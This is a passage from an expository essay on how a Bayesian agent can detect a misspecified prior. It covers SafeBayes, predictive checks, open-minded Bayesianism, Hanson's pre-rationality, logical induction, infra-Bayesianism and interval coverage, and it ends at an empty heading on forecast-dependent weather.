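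Grünwald and van Ommen fix this by slowing the learning down. They raise the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η before multiplying by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values and keeps the one for which a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the posterior at each step, would have predicted the data best. This test gives no credit for accuracy that comes only from averaging hypotheses. In the misspecified experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a value near 0.4, and its errors fell about as fast as could be expected given that half of the data points carry so little information.

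They also tried choosing η by the usual Bayesian standard, the probability of the data under the averaged forecast. This left η close to 1 and did not help, so the agent could not find the correction by its own standard of success. They admit they chose the example to be nasty, and they leave open how often real data behave this way.

### What the agent can notice

After 100 alternating tosses, the coin-watcher can compute that the probability it initially assigned to this record was about 1 in 10^31. Every other sequence with 50 ones had exactly the same probability, so the low number alone doesn't indicate a problem.

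A test chosen beforehand is much more informative. Suppose that before the first toss somebody decides to count switches, the places where a digit differs from the one before. Given that 50 of the 100 digits are ones, the agent considers all of the roughly 10^29 possible arrangements equally probable, whatever the coin's bias. The expected number of switches is then 50, with a standard deviation of about 5. The record has 99, the maximum. Only two arrangements have that many, one starting with 1 and the other with 0, so by the agent's own probabilities the chance of this was about 2 in 10^29.

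The choice has to be made before seeing the record, because anyone can find something extraordinary in a finished one. Even an ordinary jumble of digits had only a tiny probability of coming out exactly as it did.

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 for making such tests part of Bayesian practice. The prior and the hypotheses together imply a probability for every possible set of data. In a prior predictive check, the statistician picks a summary of the data, such as the number of switches, and uses these probabilities to compute the chance of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. In a posterior predictive check, the statistician first updates on the data, then simulates new data sets from the updated model and checks whether the real one resembles them. The coin-watcher's simulated runs of 100 tosses would average about 49 switches, and in practice none would have 99.

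The regression experiment produced a similar warning sign. By about the ninetieth data point, the averaged forecast had beaten the best single hypothesis by a margin that had a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the Bayesian's own assumptions. Grünwald and van Ommen also prove, under simplifying conditions, that a Bayesian is nearly certain in advance that its posterior will soon concentrate on hypotheses that make similar forecasts. If the posterior keeps failing to concentrate, the Bayesian has another sign that the model is wrong.

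### Is the agent allowed to act on the alarm?

Under Bayes' rule, the 2 in 10^29 has no effect on the coin-watcher's posterior, which would be the same if the ones and zeros had arrived in an unremarkable order. Given 50 ones and 50 zeros, the probability of 99 switches is the same for every bias, so it cancels out of every comparison between hypotheses.

Strict subjectivists think this is how it should be. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote in 1995 that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He argued that rejecting every distribution a person is willing to entertain means giving up on probability models altogether. In his view, a person willing to entertain distributions not on their list should add them and recompute the posterior.

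Gelman and Shalizi reply by separating the agent from its user. They borrow from economics the idea of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it but may not serve the principal's interests. In statistics, the Bayesian agent is software (or a fiction) that has a fixed list of hypotheses and assigns probability 1 to one of them being exactly true. The principal is the scientist, who does not believe this and can therefore check the model with non-Bayesian methods.

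One example comes from Gelman's research on American elections. He and his colleagues began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed that this model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. In *Comment* (2008), Gelman says that he assumes from the outset that a model is wrong and checks it to understand how it differs from the data.

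In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Gelman and Yao (2020) reject the idea that a prior is beyond criticism because it expresses someone's beliefs. If people could reliably write down their beliefs as a distribution, they could also write down their posterior after seeing the data, without using Bayes' rule. If they need the calculation, it is odd to treat the prior it starts from as beyond criticism. Gelman and Yao accept the consequence that model checking destroys the coherence of Bayesian inference.

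Not all subjectivists are this strict. In an online discussion with Gelman, a reader who called himself a pragmatic subjectivist wrote that people may well choose assumptions for convenience, but must believe they are close enough to the truth to be useful. A failed check would presumably change that belief. Gelman replied that a prior can represent someone's beliefs but doesn't have to, and that people had disparaged model checking on the grounds that priors must represent beliefs.

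The two camps disagree more about who is doing the reasoning than about the mathematics. Schervish is right that no posterior can reject the whole list of hypotheses, but as Gelman and Shalizi point out, a scientist can, because a scientist knows things that the list leaves out. Their solution needs a principal, which an agent that consists only of its framework doesn't have. Such an agent can follow Schervish's advice only if the extra hypotheses were on its list from the start.

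### A wider prior

The natural reply is to start with a longer list of hypotheses. Suppose the coin-watcher had given a prior probability of one in a million to a model in which each toss depends on the previous one. This model has two unknowns, the probability of a 1 after a 1 and the probability of a 1 after a 0, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over each. In this model, the first toss is equally likely to be a 1 or a 0.

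Under an even spread, the probability that the same thing happens k times out of k is 1/(k + 1). In the first 27 alternating tosses, 13 tosses follow a 1 and all of them are zeros, and 13 follow a 0 and all of them are ones. The dependent model therefore gives the record a probability of

1/2 × 1/14 × 1/14 = 1/392

while the original model, which assumes independence, gives it

14! × 13! / 28! = 1/561,632,400.

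The record favours the dependent model by a factor of about 1.43 million, just enough to overcome a handicap of a million.

| Alternating tosses | Factor in favour of dependence | Probability of the dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 46 | 0.005% |
| 20 | 18,000 | 1.7% |
| 26 | 770,000 | 44% |
| 27 | 1.4 million | 59% |
| 30 | 10 million | 91% |
| 40 | 6.7 billion | 99.99% |

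This is a strong point in favour of wide priors. Here, a wide prior turned an outside question into one the agent could answer with Bayes' rule, without a predictive check or a principal. Even a very sceptical prior delayed the answer by only about 20 tosses, because each toss roughly doubles the evidence.

But the enlarged agent is still a single coherent agent with a single distribution, so Dawid's theorem still applies. The agent is certain that it will be calibrated on any endless test set, and it can be just as wrong as before. In the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, half of the 1s are followed by a 1, and so are half of the 0s, so both of the agent's models come to forecast about one half for every toss. But if an inspector picks the tosses that follow two 1s, every one of them is a 0. Counting switches would not reveal the problem, since 100 tosses of this sequence contain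 49 switches, about as many as a fair coin would be expected to produce.

A third model, in which each toss depends on the last two, would handle this sequence but not every longer pattern. A better list of models would not solve the problem, because for any coherent forecaster, Oakes's construction gives a sequence on which that forecaster is miscalibrated. Gelman and Yao compare this to Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that any list of real numbers leaves some out. Similarly, each new model works until a problem arises that none of the models so far can handle. They imagine a computer program that analyses any data set by building larger and larger models, and argue that it would still need a separate part to criticize those models.

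An agent can't update its belief in a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", without knowing how probable that hypothesis makes the data, and a hypothesis defined only by what it excludes doesn't specify that probability. Gelman and Shalizi add that even if the agent had this number, it could greatly affect the agent's other conclusions. They also doubt that anyone could work with a prior containing every model compatible with what people know.

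### Adding hypotheses midway

If the agent cannot list every hypothesis in advance, it might add new ones as people think of them. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists should spread their probability over the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, plus a "catch-all" for the rest. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn formalized this idea in a theory they call open-minded Bayesianism. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines whether such an agent still converges to the truth.

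Wenmackers and Romeijn offer several versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's probability and predictions are symbols without values, so the agent's posteriors contain unknowns. The "silent" agent avoids this by making every statement conditional on its current list of hypotheses. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it any probability it likes and scales down the others in proportion. The "hybrid" agent also works with its current list, but it reserves a fixed amount of prior probability for new hypotheses. It takes a new hypothesis's prior from this reserve and then updates on all the data so far.

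If an ordinary Bayesian's hypotheses include the truth, its forecasts of all future events converge to the correct ones with probability one, as measured by the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the open-minded agents keep this guarantee once somebody proposes the truth, provided that the number of new hypotheses is finite. They also show that every version they test can fail to converge if new hypotheses never stop arriving.

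Suppose the silent agent is forecasting tosses of a coin that lands 1 on 90 percent of tosses, and the true hypothesis is already on its list. Every so often someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to be a 0, and the agent gives it a probability of 15 percent. Each time, the agent's forecast for a 0 is at least 15 percent when it should be 10, so its forecasts never converge to 10 percent.

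The hybrid agent's limited reserve doesn't prevent this, because people can tailor new hypotheses to old data. After 30 tosses of a fair coin, the true hypothesis assigns the record a probability of 1 in 2^30, or about one in a billion, while a hypothesis written afterwards to fit the record perfectly assigns it a probability of one. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior a million times smaller than that of the true one, it ends up about a thousand times more probable. If the agent waits long enough between proposals, such hypotheses can keep misleading it without ever exhausting its reserve.

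Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is a "forward-looking" agent, which gives new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. It keeps the limited reserve, but treats each new hypothesis as if that hypothesis had assigned the past record the same probability as the agent did. Once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's forecasts for the next toss again converge to the correct ones with probability one. This holds for any fixed rule that determines which hypotheses are added after each record and how much probability they receive.

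The forward-looking rule delays the agent's acceptance of a new model that is right. Suppose the original coin-watcher hears of the dependent model only after 100 alternating tosses and gives it a probability of one in a million. If the old tosses counted as evidence, the agent would immediately favor the model at odds of about 2 × 10^21 to one. Under the rule, the agent can use the old tosses only to estimate the model's transition probabilities, so it needs 21 more alternating tosses before it favors the model.

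Open-minded agents give up some coherence, because their probabilities before and after a new hypothesis arrives do not come from a single prior. When such assignments were charged with being inconsistent over time, the philosopher Colin Howson replied, "so what?" A more serious limitation is that the theory starts only when somebody proposes a hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide set aside the questions of where new hypotheses come from and when an agent should start looking for them. The coin-watcher could incorporate the dependent model correctly under their rule, but nothing in its own calculations would prompt it to look for one.

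## Can an agent be built to doubt its own prior?

A wider prior lets an agent notice more patterns, but leaves it just as certain that it will be calibrated. To doubt the prior itself, the agent needs to reason about something else, perhaps where the prior came from. Evolution, a careful programmer and a random number generator are not equally good sources of priors.

### Reasoning about origins

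In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) mentions someone strongly convinced that fleas sing. If this person learned that an experimenter had adjusted their brain to give them odd beliefs, keeping the conviction would seem irrational. But the standard model of Bayesian agents can't represent this reasoning, because it treats each agent's prior as the same in all possible states of the world. An agent therefore can't assign a probability to having received a different prior.

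Hanson's remedy is a larger model, in which each possibility specifies both the state of the world and which agents received which priors. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over these combined possibilities. It represents what an agent would have believed before finding out which prior it was going to get. Hanson then requires every agent to be pre-rational. If agent i has pre-prior qᵢ and prior pᵢ, then for any event E,

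qᵢ(E given that the agents' priors are p₁, p₂, …) = pᵢ(E)

The agent's prior must equal its pre-prior updated on which prior each agent received. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

Hanson's main example is inherited optimism. Suppose a brother and sister each had an even chance of getting an optimism gene from their mother or a pessimism gene from their father. Optimists start out giving a new business a 60 percent chance of surviving, and pessimists give it 40 percent. To be pre-rational, the brother must think the business has a 60 percent chance if he was born an optimist and a 40 percent chance if he was born a pessimist. He must therefore believe that his genes carry information about the business. But by Mendel's rules of inheritance, chance decides which gene a child gets, so his genes carry no such information.

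The condition also implies that, given the brother's own prior, his sister's prior carries no further information about the business. He has to believe that his gene is correlated with the economy and that hers is only insofar as it matches his. Mendel's rules apply equally to both siblings, so they can't accept those rules and still keep different priors. Hanson concludes that two Bayesians can hold different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he writes that an agent with an unusual prior has to believe "my prior had special origins".

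Nobody knows genetics before having a prior, so Hanson allows the whole condition to depend on background information, such as Mendel's rules. He also accepts that a prior may depend on attitudes that are average for the species.

### The robot and the coin

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, objected to pre-rationality with an example that Abram Demski discusses in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. To be pre-rational, the robot must think that a later coin has a 2/3 chance of heads if the programmer's toss gave it the first belief, and a 1/3 chance if the toss gave it the second. But the robot knows that the programmer's toss is unrelated to later coins, so the two chances must be equal, and no pre-prior can satisfy both requirements.

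The robot still obeys every law of probability. It knows that a coin toss set its probability to 2/3, but like any coherent agent, it expects any other value to score worse. If the toss had gone the other way, its probability would have been 1/3, and it would have expected 1/3 to score best.

*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a version in which the AI does learn. A drunk programmer sets its level of optimism by mashing the number pad. The AI's learning algorithm lets it predict the world accurately, but the random setting still skews its views about anything it doesn't know, because it lacks the evidence to correct them.

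Wei Dai took the condition to imply that a rational process must have created the agent. Hanson replied that he saw little connection, and that the point was to consider what one can learn from how one was created. Demski reads the condition as saying that a person who learns that chance set their optimism should move to the species average, and is pre-rational only after doing so. On this reading, the robot would presumably move to a probability of one half.

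Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the robot, but agrees with Wei Dai that the condition doesn't tell the robot how to fix itself. Bayes' rule will move the robot to 1/2 only if its prior already treats the story of its origin as evidence about later coins. Suppose the robot initially gives the story a probability of 10 percent. For hearing the story to lower its probability of heads from 2/3 to 1/2, the robot must also give heads a probability of about 0.685 if the story is false. A robot without this link in its prior can believe the story completely and stay at 2/3.

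Designers can build an agent to repair some damage to its beliefs. Demski imagines cosmic rays occasionally altering a robot's beliefs. Its designers could set its probabilities so that, if the damage is not too great, the robot restores its earlier beliefs when it finds evidence of a hit. This works because the designers have decided in advance what counts as damage. The robot still has to trust their repair instructions, and if they made an error in its original beliefs, it would restore that too.

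In the discussion below Demski's essay, Hanson defended his pre-rationality condition as one constraint on rationality among others. He thought that finding an algorithm that makes an agent fully rational from any starting point was too hard to do all at once. Demski compared the condition to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Nash defined the equilibrium without explaining how players would reach it, and theorists later found that reaching it is often hard. Demski thinks that it would be unfair to demand a way to reach pre-rationality at the outset, but that a lasting failure to find one would count against the condition. This seems fair, especially since no actual agent has a pre-prior, so it is unclear why an agent should care about a rule that refers to one.

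It is also unclear how much moving to the average helps. In the same discussion, a reader imagined that everyone rolls a die at birth for each question and starts with a probability equal to one tenth of the number rolled. The average is then 0.35, and the reader saw no reason to prefer it. Another participant replied that averaging removes random variation but not bias. For a true claim, the average person's squared error is about 0.45, and adopting the average reduces it to 0.42. The improvement is small because the dice had nothing to do with the question. If the same faulty process produced everyone's prior, people can agree completely about the origins of their priors and all be wrong.

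### Questioning a mind with itself

Hanson's argument gives anyone with an unusual prior a reason to doubt it. Demski contrasts it with Yudkowsky's view, which he summarises as the claim that justification has to stop somewhere. On this view, no prior rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps, so finding a bias in the process that created a prior isn't enough reason to give it up.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky does not exempt any assumption from questioning, but he thinks people can only question their assumptions with the minds they have. He justifies expecting the future to resemble the past by saying that this has worked before, and that natural selection would have eliminated brains that expected the opposite. He admits that this reasoning goes in a loop.

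Other minds can also justify their priors circularly. Yudkowsky imagines beings who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a prior that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He does not claim to have an argument that would persuade them.

But Yudkowsky's loop requires a causal story that explains how a mind's beliefs came to match the world, and the robot knows that its own story doesn't explain this. In that case, he advises changing the principle that fell short. A coherent robot can't follow this advice, since it calculates that every alternative to 2/3 is worse. It would need some way to change its probabilities other than by Bayes' rule.

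### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction offers a way to build an agent that doubts its own prior, although its inventors designed it for a different problem. A coherent agent must be certain of every mathematical truth. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the agent must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners can't do this because calculation takes time. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

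Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market.

- Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for the sentence on day n is the price of this share on day n.
- A slow deductive process announces theorems. On day n it might list every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
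- A trader looks at the prices up to and including day n and places orders to buy and sell. It must work out its orders in polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Its holdings count at whatever they could be worth, given the theorems announced so far.

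An agent is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing power can exploit its prices. This standard is weaker than the betting test for coherence, which an agent fails if it accepts even one guaranteed loss. A logical inductor may lose some money to such a trader, but its losses can't grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and takes the supertrader's orders into account when setting prices, so that no trader on the list can exploit them.

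This works only if a trader's orders change continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would trade at every price. If the trader's orders changed continuously, there would have to be a price between buying and selling at which it did neither.

A logical inductor can learn a pattern like the alternating coin's. Suppose a slow program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the agent prices every sentence of the form "output n is a 1" at 50 cents. A trader can buy a share when n is odd and sell one when n is even, making 50 cents each time. If it waits for each sentence to be settled before trading again, it never risks more than 50 cents, and its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 50 cents. Its prices approach $1 for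 odd outputs and $0 for even ones, and from some point on it prices output n almost correctly by day n, even if the program takes far longer to produce that output. Alternation doesn't have to be supplied as a hypothesis, because the algorithm eventually takes every polynomial-time trader into account.

### Calibration that the agent has to earn

Logical inductors also satisfy a calibration theorem. Let Pᵢ be the price of sentence i on day i, and let Tᵢ be 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if it isn't. An inspector gives each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, according to how far it belongs to the test set. After n sentences, the agent's bias on this test set is

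Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The theorem covers any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can list, provided each can be proved or disproved. The inspector's weights must sum to infinity and come from a rule that a trader could also use. The bias then keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero, and if it converges, its limit is zero.

This theorem has a similar formula to Dawid's, but it is about which sentences are true rather than what the forecaster expects, so it gives an outsider a reason to trust the agent's prices.

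A logical inductor can also make the correction that Dawid's rain forecaster could not. Suppose it prices a series of sentences at 30 cents each and only 20 percent of them are true. A trader that sells one share of each makes about 10 cents a share on average. The inductor has to lower its price towards 20 cents to avoid exploitation. Unlike Dawid's forecaster, it can change its probabilities just by computing for longer, because they don't have to already reflect everything that follows from its information.

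Oakes's construction defeats any coherent forecaster by making each outcome depend on the forecast. The sentence about its own price poses a similar problem for a logical inductor. An inspector who saw exact prices and could pick only the days when the price was slightly below 50 cents would find the agent badly biased, since the sentence is true on all of those days. The theorem doesn't cover this inspector, because it requires an inspector's weights, like a trader's orders, to change continuously with the price.

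The agent also needs to find out the answers. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether a very distant digit of π is even. An agent that can't predict the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50 percent. But each cluster contains about 90 percent of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a cluster the proportion of true sentences is always above 90 percent or below 10 percent. The agent's record looks badly calibrated at these points even though its probabilities were reasonable.

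In cases like this, the theorem guarantees only that the bias will keep returning to zero. The bias will settle there only if the sentences in the test set are spread out enough for the agent to learn the answer to one before it forecasts the next. Ordinary Bayesians had the same problem with the quiz whose answers came at the end.

### What logical inductors trust

Logical inductors generally do not doubt themselves, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that they learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later assign a claim a probability above 70 percent, then under that supposition it already assigns the claim at least about 70 percent. In a seminar talk, Critch (2016), one of the inventors, described the algorithm as learning to "trust itself", since it assigns a high probability to its predictions being accurate.

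The agent expects to improve on its current probabilities, and the calibration theorem partly justifies its confidence. But it has no separate way to check the process that produces the improvement. It takes the deductive process for granted, so if the axioms are wrong, no trader can profit by doubting them. It also corrects only errors that its traders can find, and the traders are limited to polynomial time, so a pattern that takes exponentially long to compute can remain in its errors forever. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this limit partly for mathematical convenience, and note that a stricter one would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

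The guarantees also apply only in the long run. If somebody replaced the agent's prices on the first million days with nonsense, the agent would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. No finite record can therefore show that an agent fails the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it converges slowly, uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to think about.

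### A set of priors

Wei Dai's programmer could have given the robot both probabilities and everything between them, instead of tossing a coin to choose between them. The theory of imprecise probability represents an agent's beliefs by a set of distributions, with a wider set expressing greater ignorance. Every robot the programmer made would then have the same set, so its beliefs wouldn't depend on an arbitrary toss.

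The agent needs a new rule for making decisions, because an action no longer has just one expected utility. A common choice is to judge each action by its worst expected utility over the set C and take the action for which this is highest:

choose the action a that maximises min { expected utility of a under P : P in C }

The states in the robot's case are heads and tails. Suppose someone offers it an even-money bet of a dollar on either one. If heads has probability p, betting on heads has an expected gain of 2p − 1 dollars, which ranges from a loss of 33 cents to a gain of 33 cents over the set. Betting on tails has the same range. The worst case is a loss either way, so the robot declines both bets. A robot that gave heads the single probability 2/3 would bet on heads.

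Now suppose the bet pays $3 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The expected gain is 4p − 1 dollars, and the decision depends on the set.

| Probabilities of heads in the set | Worst expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 only | $1.67 | Accept |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | $0.33 | Accept |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −$0.20 | Decline |
| 0 to 1 | −$1.00 | Decline |

The long-run average gain is guaranteed to be at least the worst expected gain only if the true probability is in the set. If the coin lands heads 10 percent of the time, the robot in the second row accepts the bet and loses an average of 60 cents, although its worst expected gain was 33 cents.

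Using a set of priors does not protect an agent from a bad list of hypotheses either. Suppose the coin-watcher replaces its uniform prior with a set of priors whose forecasts, after r ones in n tosses, range from r/(n + 2) to (r + 2)/(n + 2). The agent starts out completely undecided, with a range from 0 to 1, but after 100 alternating tosses the range is 0.49 to 0.51. Every prior in the set assumes that the tosses are independent, so none of them can represent the pattern, and the agent becomes almost as confident as it was with the uniform prior.

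### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism for worlds too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe in full. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which lets it describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that every 1 is followed by a 0, leaving open what follows a 0.

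Partial hypotheses can help a great deal. For example, a sequence might always have a 0 after a 1, while the digits after a 0 are too complicated for any model the agent has. An ordinary Bayesian then has no true hypothesis on its list. An infra-Bayesian agent with the partial hypothesis that a 0 follows every 1 can learn to bet on 0 after each 1 and win every time, even though it can't predict the other digits.

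The agent still needs weights for its hypotheses. For each action, it finds the worst expected utility under each hypothesis and takes the weighted average. For example, suppose it gives 90 percent to the hypothesis that the probability of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 10 percent to the hypothesis that it is between 0.1 and 0.2. The bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails has a worst expected payoff of 33 cents under the first hypothesis and −60 cents under the second. The average is 24 cents, so the agent accepts.

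Learning is more complicated than in ordinary Bayesianism. If an agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set, the worst case can change as evidence arrives, and the agent may abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Under Kosoy's update rule, the agent avoids this by also keeping track of the probability each distribution gave the evidence, and how much utility it expected in the situations the evidence has ruled out.

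An infra-Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which allows a range of possible worlds. A hypothesis is true if the actual world is one of them, which requires much less than a complete description of the world. If the hypotheses are learnable, the agent eventually does about as well as the best worst-case guarantee available under any true hypothesis on its list. However, it can't establish by its own calculations that any hypothesis on the list is true, because it looks for the worst case only among the possibilities it was given.

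Whether the set is wide enough is therefore a new question that can only be answered from outside the agent's framework. Designers can't avoid this question by including every possibility. A robot whose set allows any probability of heads from 0 to 1 will turn down every bet on the coin that it could lose, even one that pays a million dollars on heads and costs a dollar on tails.

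## Is a distribution bad when its probabilities do not match frequencies?

Judging a prior from outside requires a standard, and the most familiar one is that probabilities match frequencies. A coherent agent that gets feedback is certain in advance that it will meet this standard in the long run, so its own opinion doesn't help us judge whether it will.

Coherence guarantees a weak kind of match. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1983) argued that obeying the laws of probability is equivalent to meeting a requirement he called frequency coherence, which is roughly that an agent's credences match the frequencies in some possible set of cases. Credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial fail this requirement, because the two frequencies add up to one in any set of cases. The full frequency standard is stricter, since it requires a match with what actually happens.

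This standard is called calibration when applied to a sequence of forecasts, such as the chance of rain on each day of a year, and coverage when applied to a method of estimating an unknown quantity. A Bayesian's 95 percent interval is a range with a 95 percent posterior probability of containing the quantity. The method has correct coverage if, when the study is repeated many times with fresh data, at least 95 percent of the intervals contain the true value, whatever that value is.

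### A confident prior in the wrong place

Suppose an agent estimates the weight of a metal part from one reading of a scale. The scale's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The agent's prior for the weight is also normal, centred at 100 grams with the same standard deviation. Since the prior and the reading are equally precise, the posterior is centred halfway between 100 and the reading, with a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.71 grams. The 95 percent interval therefore extends 1.96 × 0.71 ≈ 1.39 grams on either side of the halfway point.

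If the part weighs 103 grams, the halfway point averages 101.5. The interval reaches 103 only when the scale reads 103.23 or more, which happens 41 percent of the time.

| True weight | Share of 95 percent intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 100 grams | 99% |
| 101 grams | 96% |
| 102 grams | 78% |
| 103 grams | 41% |
| 104 grams | 11% |

The agent can work out this table itself and still see no reason to change its prior. If it averages the coverage over all possible weights, using its own prior, it gets exactly 95 percent. The agent gives a probability of only about 0.3 percent to weights 3 grams or more from 100, so the low coverage figures barely affect the average. They become a criticism only if somebody has reason to think the part is much heavier than the agent expects.

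More readings of the 103-gram part would raise the coverage, to 86 percent with 10 readings and 94 percent with 100. The agent could also ignore its prior and report a single reading plus or minus 1.96 grams, which has 95 percent coverage whatever the part weighs. But this interval is 41 percent wider than the one that uses the prior. If the factory's parts vary as the prior describes, the agent that uses the prior gets shorter intervals that are right just as often.

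### How often do Bayesian intervals miss?

Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, distinguish two standards for intervals. The weaker one requires intervals to contain the true value at the stated rate on average, when true values are drawn from some distribution. Bayesian intervals meet this standard when the prior is that distribution, but can fail when it isn't. The stronger standard requires intervals to achieve the stated rate for every possible true value. Liu and colleagues recommend the stronger standard to psychologists, who often use a default prior for convenience without believing it.

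Liu and colleagues' main simulation used a regression model that predicts both the average of an outcome and how widely it varies. Each simulated study had 100 observations and either 6 or 20 unknown coefficients. They compared a narrow prior with one 50 times as wide. They drew the true coefficients from normal distributions that matched neither prior, kept them fixed, or drew them from the narrow prior. They ran 512 studies for each of the six combinations of model size and coefficient source, 3,072 in all.

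With 6 coefficients, the ordinary Bayesian results were acceptable when the true values were drawn from the normal distributions, but missed too often in some tests when the true values were fixed. With 20, they missed too often in both cases, particularly in statements about all the coefficients at once. When the true values were drawn from the narrow prior, that prior gave valid results, as the theory predicts. The wide prior still missed considerably too often in statements about all 20 coefficients, so making a prior vague does not guarantee good coverage. In this last condition, the sampling program that computes the posterior failed to converge in 150 of the 512 studies. Liu and colleagues excluded these, and their overall conclusion was the same when they compared all the methods on only the remaining studies.

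They also propose a correction that simulates new data for each candidate set of coefficients and counts how often the simulated data fit that candidate at least as badly as the real data do. Among candidates that fit the real data equally well, the method uses the most cautious result. The corrected regions had valid coverage in almost every condition.

In data on 82 patients hospitalized for depression, the ordinary Bayesian analysis found strong evidence that the spread of depression scores changed with patients' belief in fate. After the correction, the evidence was only moderate, and a straight line with constant spread was largely sufficient to describe the data.

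In a second simulation, with a model that explains 5 or 15 measured variables by one hidden factor, ordinary Bayesian results generally remained valid and were sometimes too cautious. So the first simulation does not show that Bayesian intervals usually miss. When Liu and colleagues left a small effect out of the first model, no method kept its stated coverage, including their own. Correct coverage "for every truth" therefore applies only to truths on the list of hypotheses. It protects against a badly weighted prior but not against misspecification.

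It also does not cover every claim an agent might make. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem by Balch, Martin and Ferson that, if the truth is fixed and the prior is spread out, there is always a false claim that the agent will usually consider highly probable. For the 103-gram part, one such claim is that its weight is not within 0.01 grams of 103. The agent gives this claim a probability of at least 98.8 percent whatever the scale reads. Few people would fault the agent for this, because it would also give a high probability to the weight being outside any other range that narrow.

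### Calibrated on which cases?

Calibration depends on how an inspector groups the forecasts. The table below covers the first 100 tosses of the alternating coin.

| Group | Tosses | Average forecast for a 1 | Actual frequency of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tosses | 100 | 51% | 50% |
| Every third toss | 33 | 51% | 52% |
| Tosses that follow a 1 | 50 | 52% | 0% |
| Tosses with a forecast of exactly one half | 50 | 50% | 100% |

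An inspector who looks at all the tosses, or every third one, will find the agent well calibrated. If the inspector looks only at the tosses that follow a 1, as Dawid suggested for this kind of forecaster, the agent's probabilities will be far from the frequencies.

The last row shows that even the ordinary check, which groups equal forecasts together, depends on rounding. The agent's forecast is exactly one half before every 1 and slightly higher before every 0. From the hundredth toss on, every forecast rounds to 50 percent, so an inspector who rounds to the nearest percent cannot see the difference.

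Dawid discusses H. V. Roberts's attempt to define the "true" probability of rain as its frequency on days that are identical in all relevant respects at the time of the forecast. Dawid doubts that anyone could select such days in practice, or that forecasters would agree on them.

Alternatively, the inspector could use every group that a computer program can pick out from the past record and the current forecast. This very strict test largely removes the arbitrariness. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his criterion of calibration must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the forecasts they agree on as objectively correct for that sequence of outcomes. For the alternating coin, these forecasts approach 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the coin-watcher fails the test.

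But the correct forecasts depend on the forecasters' information. Someone who knows only the past weather and someone who also has satellite images can give different probabilities for tomorrow and both be calibrated relative to what they know. The strict test also applies only to endless sequences. For any finite record, some program picks out exactly the days on which it rained, and every forecaster who was less than certain would fail on that group. The inspector therefore has to choose a limited number of groups in advance, and the verdict depends on which groups are chosen.

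### Weather that responds to the forecast

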